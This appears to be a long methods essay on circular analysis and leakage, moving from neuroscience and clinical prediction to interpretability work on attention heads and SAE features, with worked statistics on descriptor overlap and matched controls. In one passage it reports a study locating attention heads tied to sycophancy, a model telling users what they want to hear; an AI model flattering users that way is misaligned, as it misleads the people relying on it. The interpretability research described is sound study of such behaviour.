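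Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. In those studies, complex machine-learning models had seemed to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. The error had affected the main conclusion of this line of research. The counts of papers alone aren't enough to tell whether that also happened in the other fields.

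### Known facts presented as discoveries

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a form of circularity that does not depend on noise. Network neuroscientists treat the brain as a set of nodes joined by links and look for patterns in the wiring. They already know that parts of the mammalian cortex form tight clusters, or modules, and that some regions have far more connections than others. A network with these two properties will tend to have several others. For example, modular networks automatically have "small-world" structure, in which nodes form many closed triangles but shortcuts also join distant parts of the network.

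Studies nevertheless reported small-world structure as a separate finding, because they compared the brain with random networks that had no modules. Rubinov recommends comparing it with random networks that share everything already known about the wiring. In an invented example, a cortical network scored 3.02 on a made-up measure of how easily its core could be controlled. Random networks that matched only the number of connections at each node had a median of 2.72, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Random networks that also matched the modules had a median of 3.00, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36), so the high score reflected the modules that were already known.

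To estimate how common this is, Rubinov read 235 articles that ten journals published between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 61% used a network model. Within that group, 56% (95% interval: 48% to 64%) accepted a new feature without testing it against known facts that probably explained it. Applying these shares to 11,395 articles from 2013 to 2022 gives about 3,900 affected studies, which Rubinov reports as "more than three thousand".

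This estimate is less reliable than the fMRI count. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors of judgement, and Rubinov made all the judgements alone. The small sample came from prominent journals, while the larger set covered all journals. The estimate also depends on Rubinov's view of what the field already knew, and the argument that one group of features is redundant cites Rubinov's own earlier paper.

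New scans would not expose the problem, because the modules and everything that follows from them would still be there. The problem is therefore closer to a shared quantity than to shared data. In a find-then-filter pipeline, the filter overlaps with the discovery score, whereas in Rubinov's cases a new measurement overlaps with an established fact. In both, the researchers could have predicted the test result.

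Rubinov adds that measurement artefacts are unwanted, like noise, but recur, like knowledge, in new data collected under the same conditions. The bug in the code that Huang started from is one such artefact.

### What carries over to neural networks

| Case | What the two steps shared | Size of the error | Effect of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding from fMRI | Data | Over 90% accuracy on random numbers | Accuracy falls to chance |
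| Testing a selected brain region | Data | 20% false positives instead of 5% | Rate returns to 5% |
| Brain–trait correlations | Data and quantity | Disputed; one estimate is 0.12 | Inflation disappears, and what remains is a replication |
| Choosing genes before cross-validation | Data | Near-zero error rates | Error rises to its true level |
| Illegitimate predictors | Quantity | Varies by study | None, if the predictor still gives away the answer |
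| Redundant network features | Quantity, through known facts | Perhaps 3,000 studies | None |

Most of the error in the brain-trait studies came from very small samples. With 20 human subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.68 to reach p < 0.001. Language model researchers can usually generate thousands of prompts, and with 1,000 independent prompts the threshold falls to about 0.10. They can also easily avoid reusing the discovery data, because running the filter on a new batch takes little more than the extra compute.

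New prompts help less if they all come from one template, because they may share its quirks, as related test cases do in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey. New prompts also don't add models to the sample, so a study of three models has a sample of three for any claim about language models in general, however many prompts it uses.

Prompts are easy to generate, but using more of them can make it harder to notice that discovery and filtering rely on the same quantity. Each component's ablation effect becomes more stable with more prompts, so a filter that repeats the discovery measurement will agree with it more closely. In contrast, a brain-imaging result that was mostly noise tends to fail when someone repeats the study.

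Interpretability researchers can follow up a recording of a neural network's activity by ablating part of the network to find out what depends on it. fMRI alone records brain activity but cannot switch off a region, so the follow-up test is often another analysis of the same kind of recording.

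## Deciding which descriptors to leave out of the discovery step

A researcher who plans to confirm attention heads by ablation has to keep ablation effects out of the discovery score. Deleting the "ablation effect" column is often not enough, because other descriptors may measure much the same thing under different names. Ablation effects can also influence discovery if the researcher uses them to choose other settings, such as the number of clusters.

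### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and the filter quantity.
2. List every descriptor that affects which components reach the shortlist.
3. Trace each descriptor to the measurement behind it.
4. Class each descriptor by how far it overlaps with the filter quantity.
5. Remove the overlapping descriptors, or move them to the filter.
6. Check whether the remaining descriptors still predict the filter quantity among null components.

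The researcher needs to settle her claim first, because it determines which components count as null and therefore which descriptors to leave out of discovery. Ranking heads by ablation effect is acceptable if she claims only that removing certain heads raises the loss, but not if she claims that those heads perform copying.

To trace a descriptor, she writes down which activations it reads, on which prompts, whether it involves an intervention, and which output it scores. She has to get this from the code because names are unreliable. The faulty routine that Huang inherited was a natural way to write "zero out head *h*", but it altered a mixture of all the heads in the layer. Conversely, a column called "importance" may turn out to hold ablation effects.

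Tracing puts each descriptor in one of five classes. The examples here assume that the filter is the ablation effect.

| Class | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Ablation effect on the discovery prompts | Remove |
| Transform | Its square, its rank, or its share of the layer's total | Remove |
| Approximation | A gradient-based estimate of the same effect | Remove |
| Partly overlapping | Direct effect on the logits | Remove, split or move to the filter |
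| Separate | Attention to the earlier copy of a word | Keep, then check |

Approximations of the filter quantity are easy to overlook because they involve no ablation. For example, if the filter is activation patching, an attribution-patching score among the descriptors is a noisy estimate of the filter quantity.

Partial overlap takes more thought. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word before it converts them to probabilities. A head can change them directly, by adding its output to the final sum, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Ablation removes both effects, so

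ablation effect = direct effect + effect through later components

If the two parts of the ablation effect are uncorrelated and have equal variance among null heads, the direct effect has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the ablation effect. The correlation will differ in a real network, where later components sometimes compensate for a missing head.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) has this kind of overlap. It ranks heads in a classifier by combining how far each head's output points towards the decision with how much the head contributes, then ablates the top six. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.014. It fell by 0.009 for six heads chosen by direction alone and by 0.007 for six chosen by contribution alone. The paper presents these results as confirmation that its score finds components with a causal role. Some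 drop was likely anyway, because ablating a head removes the push towards the decision for which it was selected. Comparing the three rankings is more informative, because all three overlap with ablation to some extent.

A descriptor in the "separate" class, such as the attention focus Xu used to group heads, contains no part of the filter quantity. It can still predict the filter quantity among null components, as output size probably does, so the procedure needs its last step.

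Some overlapping descriptors are worth moving to the filter instead of deleting. For example, the direct effect on the logits could serve as a second test there, although it would not independently confirm the ablation result. A descriptor that only approximates the filter's measurement is rarely worth moving, because the filter already measures the same thing more accurately.

### Deleting one column of six

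Suppose the researcher scores each component by averaging six descriptors, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shortlists the top 5%. Among null components, the descriptors are independent and normally distributed. One descriptor is the filter quantity, which is stable enough that measuring it again gives the same value.

When the discovery score is an average of descriptors, its correlation with the filter quantity is the sum of the descriptors' correlations with that quantity, divided by the standard deviation of the descriptors' sum. With six independent descriptors, one of which is the filter quantity, the correlation is 1/√6, or 0.41. The top 5% of components average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the discovery score, so the null components among them average 2.06 × 0.41, or 0.84, standard deviations above the mean on the filter quantity.

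If one of the other five descriptors is a gradient-based estimate that correlates at 0.9 with the filter quantity, the correlation rises to (1 + 0.9) / √(6 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68, and the excess rises to 1.40.

| Descriptors in the score | Correlation with the filter quantity | Average excess on the filter | Null components passing a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, including the filter quantity | 0.41 | 0.84 | 19% |
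| Six, including the filter quantity and a near-copy | 0.68 | 1.40 | 37% |
| Five, after deleting only the filter quantity | 0.40 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Four, after deleting both | 0 | 0 | 5% |

Deleting only the filter quantity's own column leaves an excess of 0.83, almost the same as keeping that column and having no near-copy. The near-copy is slightly less accurate than the original, but the deletion raises its share of the score from a sixth to a fifth. A paper could truthfully report that its discovery score contained no ablation results and still have almost four times the stated false-positive rate.

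### Screening by correlation

A correlation threshold would catch a near-copy that correlates at 0.9 with an excluded variable. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold in CoDaS, a group of language-model agents that search health data for variables associated with a disease. One of its targets was HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance calculated from fasting glucose and fasting insulin. CoDaS excludes the target and those two variables before the search begins. Because the agents can construct new variables, it also computes the rank correlation between every candidate and every excluded variable, and drops any candidate with a correlation above 0.85 or below -0.85.

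Kim and colleagues showed the need for such a rule by switching off parts of the system. Without either the overlap analysis or the debate stage, in which agents challenge each candidate, the predictive model reached an R² of 0.963, meaning it accounted for 96.3% of the variation in HOMA-IR. The full system reached 0.389. Disguised copies of excluded variables, such as the square of glucose, caused the difference. Switching off only the debate gave 0.407, so the overlap analysis seems to have prevented most of the inflation.

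Squared glucose passed 10 of 11 statistical checks. Most of those checks test whether a correlation is real and stable, for example by using held-out participants or resampling the data. HOMA-IR is calculated from glucose, so its correlation with squared glucose is real and stable, and these checks could not expose the circularity.

A threshold on rank correlation works well for finding transforms like squaring, which keeps positive numbers in the same order. Kim and colleagues say that such copies typically exceed 0.95 and that no candidate fell between 0.80 and 0.90, so a slightly different threshold would have given the same results. But the threshold can miss transforms that change the ranks. For example, a component's distance from the average ablation effect can have a rank correlation near zero with the effect itself.

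Descriptors can also partly overlap with the discovery quantity when their correlation with it is far below the threshold. The rule would keep the direct effect on the logits, at 0.71, which would leave an excess of 0.65 in a five-descriptor score. In CoDaS, sleep variability had a correlation of only 0.252 with depression score, but the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, which readers can see from the questionnaire but could not infer from a correlation of that size.

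CoDaS also rejected the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol, which correlated with HOMA-IR at 0.542, because both are already standard clinical measures of metabolism. But it kept the ratio of cholesterol to HDL among the candidates. Judging variables by what they mean can catch overlaps that a threshold misses, but it is harder to do consistently.

### What a correlation across all components mixes together

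A descriptor can correlate with the filter quantity because it detects real components or because it overlaps with the filter. A single correlation across all components isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 components are real, and the real ones average 4 standard deviations higher than the null ones on the filter quantity. Descriptor A also averages 4 standard deviations higher for real components but is unrelated to the filter quantity among null ones. Descriptor B is no higher for real components but correlates with the filter quantity at 0.57 within each group. Both descriptors correlate with the filter quantity at 0.43 across all 1,000 components.

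The researcher should keep descriptor A, which finds real components and leaves the null pass rate at 5%. Ranking by B finds real components no more often than chance, and 29% of the null components on the resulting shortlist pass. A strict threshold would remove both descriptors, and a loose one would keep both.

She might try to solve this by subtracting from each descriptor the part that the filter quantity predicts. This makes the overall correlation zero, but among null components the adjusted version of A has a correlation of about −0.40 with the filter quantity. The discovery step therefore still depends on the filter quantity, but negatively, so components that would do well on the filter are now less likely to make the shortlist.

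The independence condition applies only to null components, and a researcher doesn't know which components are null. To test a claim about copying, she could measure the quantity used for discovery and the one used for filtering on prompts that give the model nothing to copy. Any correlation between them on those prompts must come from something other than copying. This is only a rough guide, because heads may behave differently when there is nothing to copy.

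### Testing the descriptors together

Several descriptors can jointly reconstruct the filter quantity even if each correlates only weakly with it. For example, four descriptors together might nearly determine the damage from ablating a head: how sharply the head attends, how large its output is, how well that output matches the right word, and how much later layers rely on it.

If ten mutually uncorrelated descriptors each have a correlation of 0.3 with the filter quantity, their average has a correlation of 10 × 0.3 / √10, or 0.95, with it. A cutoff of 0.85 applied to each descriptor separately would keep all ten. The null components in the top 5% on that average would then score 1.96 standard deviations above the mean on the filter quantity, a larger bias than in any row of the six-descriptor table.

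Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, propose a test that considers sets of variables together. They designed it for datasets in which someone has defined the label by a formula and then left the formula's ingredients among the inputs. It uses a generalised additive model, which predicts the label as a sum of curves, one for each input:

prediction = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

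In this test, the researcher first fits a model to each subset of the candidate inputs and looks for the simplest model that reproduces the label almost perfectly. She then adds the remaining inputs to that model and checks whether their curves are flat. If they are, that model's original inputs already contain everything that determines the label.

Hagmann and Riezler tried this on a score that grades liver failure from 0 to 4 based on the level of bilirubin in the blood. Using four other blood and heart measurements, the model explained 26% of the variation in the score. Adding bilirubin raised this to 100% and flattened the curves for the other four measurements. For kidney failure, where the score depends on creatinine and urine output, adding those two measurements raised the figure from 25% to 95%. All six candidate inputs correlated moderately with the kidney score, so no correlation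 threshold would have separated the two that define it from the other four. Hagmann and Riezler conclude that thresholds are unsuitable for identifying such inputs.

To adapt the test, a researcher would treat the filter quantity as the label and the descriptors as inputs. In the example with ten weak descriptors, the model would explain about 90% of the variation in the filter quantity, clearly revealing a dependence that no single correlation shows. She should judge the fit on held-out components, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, compared with the liver model's 323,404 training measurements, and flexible curves could fit so few points closely by chance.

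The test is clearest when the fit is nearly perfect. Hagmann and Riezler also studied a system that searches for earlier patents relevant to a new one, with relevance labels derived from citations. Without any citation data, two measures of text similarity legitimately predicted 62% of the variation in relevance. A descriptor set that explains 62% of the variation in the filter quantity could therefore reflect true association, overlap or both. When a network received only one of the three kinds of citation, the similarity measures still contributed strongly to its predictions, so flat curves are not a reliable sign of partial overlap.

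The test can also miss an input that is part of the definition. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, applied it to sepsis, which their data defined as a suspected infection plus an organ-failure score of at least 2. The test identified the infection variable but not the organ-failure score. Of 28,122 observations with a suspected infection, only 522 had a score below 2, so infection alone nearly determined the label. The test could likewise miss a descriptor that barely varies across the discovery prompts but varies more across the filter prompts.

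Both checks can find overlaps that tracing missed, but passing them does not justify keeping a descriptor that tracing has shown to contain the filter quantity.

### A descriptor list from a protein model

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid when a similar segment appears twice in the protein. In ESM-3, attribution patching picked out 149 of 1,152 attention heads in at least four of five runs. The researchers measured descriptors for these heads and used k-means to sort the heads into three clusters. One held 99 heads that attend at a fixed distance, another held 43 that favour certain amino acids, and the third held 7 induction heads, which attend from one copy of the segment to the matching position in the other.

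A summary in the main text lists seven descriptors, but the appendix defines nine, and the clustering used all nine. The table below classifies them for a hypothetical filter that ablates each head and measures how much the log-probability of the correct amino acid falls.

| Descriptor | What it measures | Overlap with the ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position, amino-acid bias, boundary attention, attention entropy, repeat focus | Attention weights | Separate |
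| Context sensitivity | Change in attention when the other copy of the segment changes | Separate |
| Induction score | Half attention between matching positions, half whether the head's output favours the token it attends to | Partial, through the second half |
| Residual contribution | Size of the head's output relative to its layer's whole update | Partial |
| Vocabulary entropy | How evenly the head's output spreads probability over possible tokens | Partial |

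To confirm the induction cluster by ablation, a researcher would therefore drop the last two descriptors and keep only the attention half of the induction score. She would also have to replace the initial selection of 149 heads. Attribution scores are not among the nine descriptors, but they determined which heads could enter a cluster, and they approximate the effect of patching. Ablating nearly any group of those 149 heads would probably do more damage than ablating heads from the rest of the model.

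Pomerants and colleagues did not use such a filter. To check the clusters, they ran a Welch ANOVA, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ, on each descriptor. Every descriptor differed between clusters at p < 0.01, which they present as verification that the clusters are distinct. But k-means had formed the clusters from these same nine descriptors, so the test would tend to find differences even in noise.

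The size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values. The 7 induction heads average 0.65 on the induction score, compared with 0.03 and 0.05 in the other clusters. Each average is based on about 3,000 proteins, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. It is reasonable to believe that these heads behave differently, but the ANOVA does not help show that the heads fall into three kinds.

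A later analysis overlaps with the descriptors less obviously. Pomerants and colleagues measured how much each cluster's output directly favours the correct amino acid and found that induction heads were the first to promote it, in the middle layers. Heads were assigned to that cluster partly because they attended to the matching position and favoured the token there. In this task that token was the correct answer, so the selection criteria largely guaranteed that these heads would promote it, but not the layer at which they would do so.

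### Routes that bypass the descriptor list

For ESM-C, three clusters scored best on one standard criterion and two scored best on another. Pomerants and colleagues chose three because that separated the fixed-distance heads from the amino-acid heads and made the clusters easier to interpret. They had already seen these patterns by eye and designed several descriptors to capture them. The clusters therefore match the patterns partly because of their own choices, and they acknowledge that hand-made descriptors may have made them miss other behaviours.

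This choice did not involve an ablation filter, but it easily could. Suppose a researcher tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the version whose clusters do best under ablation. If the nine results were independent and there were no real effect, the best would average 1.49 standard deviations above zero. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring versions share most of their clusters, but the ablation results would still have influenced the discovery step.

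Thresholds and weights can also bring the filter quantity into the discovery step. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, for example, took an attention threshold from an ablation sweep. A researcher might also train a small model to weight her descriptors so that they predict ablation effects. The descriptors would contain only attention patterns, but the score would estimate the ablation effects she later filters by.

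Prompts can also carry information about a descriptor into the discovery step. To find important neurons, Pomerants and colleagues altered one copy of each segment using BLOSUM62, a table of how readily evolution replaces one amino acid with another. They then reported that many of these neurons respond to groups of amino acids from the same table. They recognised the risk and repeated the search with randomly shuffled segments. This recovered 83% of the original neurons, and 73.5% of the neurons they had matched to BLOSUM62 or other biological groups. Most of the result therefore holds, but perhaps a quarter of the biological neurons depend on how the researchers built the prompts.

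Measurements from another time can also reintroduce the filter quantity into the discovery step. Riezler and Hagmann warn in lecture slides on validity that a patient's earlier measurements can make a forecast circular because they resemble the later ones that define the disease. Similarly, an ablation effect from an earlier training checkpoint of the same model could nearly duplicate the filter quantity, even though the weights differ.

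The filter's influence on discovery is harder to trace when people adjust the pipeline after seeing filter results. Kim and colleagues withheld performance figures from the human experts who advised CoDaS so that the experts could not choose variables to suit the target. But the language-model agents saw the direction of each correlation and a range for its p-value before they proposed new variables. A researcher can limit this problem by fixing the descriptors, weights, thresholds and number of clusters before she first runs the filter. If she changes any of them afterwards, she should record the change and treat the earlier filter run as part of discovery.

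### What exclusion costs

Removing overlapping descriptors usually lowers a discovery score, but some of the apparent loss is harmless. Hagmann and Riezler's patent network reached an F1 score of 100% when trained with citation data and 75.9% when trained without it. The network trained with citations scored 100% by reproducing the rule behind the labels, and its score fell to 0% when Hagmann and Riezler blanked out the citation fields at test time.

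Leaving out descriptors can also make discovery miss real components, and how many it misses depends on whether the remaining descriptors detect them. In the earlier example, the score combines six descriptors, including the filter quantity and its near-copy. Suppose the cut-off lets 5% of null components pass discovery. If real components average 1 standard deviation higher than null components on every descriptor, the score finds 69% of them. It still finds 64% after the researcher removes both overlapping descriptors and resets the cut-off. But if real components average 3 standard deviations higher on the filter quantity and its near-copy and no different on the other four, the full score again finds 69%, while the reduced score finds only 5%, the same rate at which null components pass.

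*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports something like the second case in its search for heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One head, the seventh in layer 30, did not stand out on any measure of attention, and the researchers found it only by ablation. A pipeline that ranked heads by attention and used ablation only to filter them would have missed it.

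It is better to keep a descriptor in the discovery step if missing a component would do more harm than listing a false one. For example, a researcher who wants to find every head that might produce a dangerous output should rank heads by ablation effect and follow up the whole list. Keeping the descriptor also makes sense if her other descriptors barely detect what she is looking for, or if her claim is about the effect of removing heads. In all these cases, she cannot then claim that a second ablation confirms what the heads do.

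She can also produce two lists. The first contains components she found without using the filter quantity, and for these, passing the filter is evidence. The second contains components she found only with the full score, which she reports as candidates for some other test. The head in layer 30 would belong on the second list.

Replacing the filter is sometimes easier than giving up the descriptors. Hagmann and Riezler point to a sepsis dataset in which doctors recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. These judgements agreed only weakly with the official formula's labels (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Researchers could therefore keep the formula's ingredients as inputs with little risk of circularity. One finding was that high platelet counts went with a higher risk of sepsis, which contradicts the formula.

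## Confirming candidates with a different measurement

When the discovery score does not include the quantity used to filter candidates, how strongly passing the filter supports a candidate depends on what the researcher compares it with. Two studies from 2026, one on attention heads and one on SAE features, describe such tests in enough detail to judge them.

### Grouping heads by when they focus

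Xu's study of head groups is based on the idea that heads that work together should narrow their attention in response to the same inputs. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any single token, regardless of which token it was. A value near 1 means the head attends almost entirely to one token, and a low value means it spreads its attention widely.

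Xu then marked each head as focused (+1) or unfocused (−1) on each input, depending on whether the weight was above that head's own median. Every head is therefore focused on half the inputs, and heads can differ only in which half. To find the heads that go together, Xu predicted each head's mark from the marks of all the others:

log-odds(head *i* is focused) = *b*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ

*s*ⱼ is the mark of head *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight in predicting head *i*. A large weight means head *j* helps predict head *i* even when all the other heads are known, so two heads that are related only because both follow a third have little weight between them. Xu averaged the two weights for each pair, ignored their signs, and divided the heads into groups so that most of the strong links fell within a group.

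Xu chose how many groups to form and which one to test using labels from an earlier screen, which had sorted heads by the kind of token they attend to. Xu kept the number of groups that gave the best match with the labels, then picked a group by its size, its isolation and how many of its labelled heads shared a label. The labels come from attention patterns, as the clustering does, so using them brought in no ablation results. However, the tests can't establish what the clustering would have found without the labels.

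### Ablating the groups

Xu zeroed each chosen group and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Two of the tests used sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears, A appears again at the end, and the model should continue with B. The other tests used natural text.

| Model and inputs | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change for random sets (mean ± SD) |
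|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, random tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, random tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural text like that used for discovery | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

The first row is the clearest case. Its five heads are all in OLMo's first layer, and the links among them are 5.8 times as strong as their links to other heads. Removing these five raised the loss by 1.78, as much as removing all 16 heads in the layer. Xu takes this as a sign that the five heads account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to the task.

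The statistical evidence for this group is thin. Its effect is 1.83 standard deviations above the average for the random sets, but that standard deviation is estimated from only five sets. A group no different from the random ones would have a larger effect than all five one time in six. If the random sets' effects are normally distributed, the p-value is about 0.09 after accounting for the small sample. Xu could have drawn 462 different sets of five from the layer's 11 other heads.

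It is also unclear what the ablation damaged. OLMo gave the right token on only 20 of these 2,000 inputs before the ablation, and on 5 after it. Its initial loss was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 it would have got by guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens used to build the sequences. After the ablation the loss was 11.33, worse than the 10.8 it would have got by guessing evenly over its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This looks more like general disruption than the loss of a copying skill, which the model barely had. The five heads mainly attend to the current token, so they aren't obvious candidates for looking up an earlier one.

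OLMo's result on natural text is more convincing. Removing ten heads cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing each random set of heads slightly improved the loss. However, all ten heads are in the first two layers, and Xu reports controls from the same layers only for the two random-token tests. If the controls here were random heads from anywhere in the model, part of the gap may arise because later layers depend on the early ones.

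Pythia's result on natural text depends on the choice of measure. The loss hardly changed, but the logit of the right token fell by 3.00, and Xu recommends this logit as the main indicator. A logit has meaning only relative to the other logits, as the formula for the loss makes clear:

loss = log Σ exp(all logits) − logit of the right token

If the right token's logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the log-sum-exp term in the loss must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of the competing tokens therefore fell almost as far as the right token's. Xu suggests that later layers partly make up for the missing heads, but a general drop in all the logits would produce the same numbers. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

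### A group whose removal improved the loss

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 64 small subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. On natural text, Xu's clustering at first produced groups that matched the attention labels only about as well as chance. Their agreement score was 0.006, where chance gives about 0 and a perfect match gives 1.

Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which subnetworks an input goes through. Xu sorted the inputs into four sets by route and clustered the heads separately in each, which raised the best agreement to 0.191. To check whether the smaller sets alone had caused the increase, Xu split the inputs into four random sets, ten times. The best agreement for these random splits averaged 0.085 and never reached 0.191, which was 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

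Xu then ablated 22 heads found using the inputs where the agreement was highest. The loss fell by 0.65 on those inputs and by 1.25 on the rest, both much larger improvements than ablating random sets of heads produced. If these heads were useful on the inputs used to find them, ablating them should have raised the loss there.

The careful check against random divisions gave no way to predict this failure. Both the groups and the labels it compared were formed from attention weights, so it tested whether the grouping was real but could not show whether the group affected the output.

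This case also shows why a researcher should fix the direction of the effect beforehand. The group's effect on the loss differed from that of the random sets by 5.6 standard deviations on the discovery inputs and 12.9 on the other inputs. Under a test only for a difference from random heads, this would have counted as a strong success. Xu's rule required the loss to rise and both accuracy and the correct token's logit to fall.

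The failure is slightly less clear-cut than Xu describes. On the discovery inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu lists this as another effect in the wrong direction, but under the rule such a fall counts as damage. The group still fails because the loss improved. However, random ablations also improved the loss in all three natural-text tests, so the loss may be a poor measure of damage on these inputs.

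Attention patterns also failed to match function when Xu ran the ablations on earlier training checkpoints. In OLMo, after 2 billion training tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but they were already needed for accuracy. In Pythia 1B, after 1 billion tokens, heads already attended sharply to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. Ablation is therefore useful as a filter, because it can contradict an attention descriptor in either direction.

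### Choosing the random sets

A matched control needs to resemble the candidate in everything that could affect the filter, except the property claimed for the candidate. For heads, this means matching at least the number removed and the layers they come from. Huang compared the copying heads in GPT-2 small, four of which are in the first two layers, with random sets chosen with and without matching layers. Matching the layers raised the random sets' average effect from 0.029 to 0.051, still far below the selected heads' 0.412, so in that case it made little difference to the comparison.

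The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If *k* out of *B* sets do at least as much damage as the candidate, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

With five comparison sets of heads, the p-value can't fall below about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Huang used 1,000, which took almost no extra computation because each set's effect was an average of single-head effects that Huang had already measured.

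That shortcut works for a claim about the average head but not for a claim about a group, because the effect of removing several heads can differ from the sum of their individual effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed four heads from a small model trained to retrieve codewords. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37, but removing all four together lowered it by 69. A fair control for a group therefore has to remove whole groups, and each group needs its own run of the model.

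One random set is rarely enough, because a researcher can't know how much the results vary between sets until she has run several. In the same study, Xu removed a random set of heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy on the A B task rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%. A single control could have made the selected heads look vital or unremarkable, depending on which set was drawn. Xu could not find out why the random removals helped. In OLMo 1B, eight random sets all gave accuracies between 0.75% and 1.95%, so one would have been fairly representative.

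### From enrichment to ablation

Researchers often name an SAE feature after the text on which it is active. If it is active mostly just before the word "river", they may conclude that the model uses it to predict "river". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how often that second step is justified. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, and for each SAE feature they found the next token *C* with the highest enrichment:

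enrichment = P(next token is *C*, given that the SAE feature is active) / P(next token is *C*)

An SAE feature counted as associated with its token if its enrichment was above 4. Each of the four layers had between 605 and 1,453 such features, and the researchers took the 150 most enriched from each layer.

They split the text into three parts, using the first 60% to train the autoencoders, the next 20% to calculate enrichment, and the last 20% for the ablations. Each part was a continuous block of Wikipedia text, so the three contained different articles. With only two parts, the enrichment scores would have had to share text with either the autoencoder training or the ablations. If they had shared the training text, an SAE feature could have looked enriched only because it had adapted to the quirks of that text.

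For the ablation, the researchers subtracted each SAE feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured how much the loss rose. They compared the rise at positions just before *C* with the rise everywhere else:

*S* = (rise before *C* − rise elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

An SAE feature passed if *S* exceeded 1.96 and ablating the feature raised the loss before *C*. The second condition matters because *S* could also be high if the ablation lowered the loss everywhere, but by less before *C*.

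The researchers could not test 195 of the 600 selected SAE features. Four had no suitable control, and the other 191 had tokens that appeared fewer than 30 times in the last part of the text, which was held out for ablation. Most of those tokens did not appear there at all. Of the 191 features, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and never in the held-out text. Testing on held-out text therefore exposed a weakness in the selection, since many of the apparently distinct discoveries came from one article about someone called Townsend.

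Of the remaining 405, 45% passed. If the SAE features with rare tokens counted as failures, the figure would be 31%. The researchers leave these features out because there was no data to test them. The untested features were about as enriched as the tested ones, so leaving them out probably doesn't favour the strongest candidates.

For each candidate, the researchers tested three matched controls on the candidate's token. These were other SAE features from the same layer with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different top tokens. Only 0.5% of the controls passed, and the 95% interval for the difference in pass rates between candidates and controls is 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment therefore helps predict which SAE features matter for a token, even though more than half of the candidates tested did not pass.

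### What the matched controls leave out

The gap between 45% and 0.5% partly reflects how the ablation works. Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution changes the model directly only at positions where that SAE feature is active. By Bayes' rule, enrichment can also be written as

enrichment = P(SAE feature is active, given that the next token is *C*) / P(SAE feature is active)

Suppose an SAE feature is active at 1% of positions and has an enrichment of 55, about the median for those tested. It will be active at 55% of the positions before *C*. A control with the same firing rate and no link to *C* will be active at only about 1% of those positions, so ablating it can hardly affect the prediction of *C*, whatever it represents. The two measurements partly overlap, because ablation changes the model only where the feature is active, and enrichment is calculated from where the feature is active.

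A stricter control would disturb the same positions in a different way, for example by subtracting a random vector of equal length wherever the candidate is active. If that raised the loss before *C* just as much, the candidate's own direction would have no special connection to *C*. *Null Controls* reports no such comparison, so its figures are better evidence that enriched SAE features matter where they are active than that each one specifically promotes its token.

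The researchers also revised the analysis after seeing a first result of 46% for the candidates and 7% for the controls. They had decided in advance on the main measure, the rule for selecting SAE features and the condition for withdrawing the claim. The revisions included the three-way split, the switch to next tokens and the new ablation method. The final figures therefore come from an analysis shaped by earlier filter results. But the first run had already shown a large difference in all four layers, so the revisions did not create it.

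### Testing the test

If a candidate fails, either it lacks the claimed property or the filter couldn't detect it. A positive control, which is a component or direction that ought to pass, helps distinguish these explanations. As a control, the researchers used the gradient to calculate the direction in the model's activations that most increases the logit of *C*. Removing that direction should damage the prediction of *C* more than other predictions.

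| Model and layer | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the opposite effect | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
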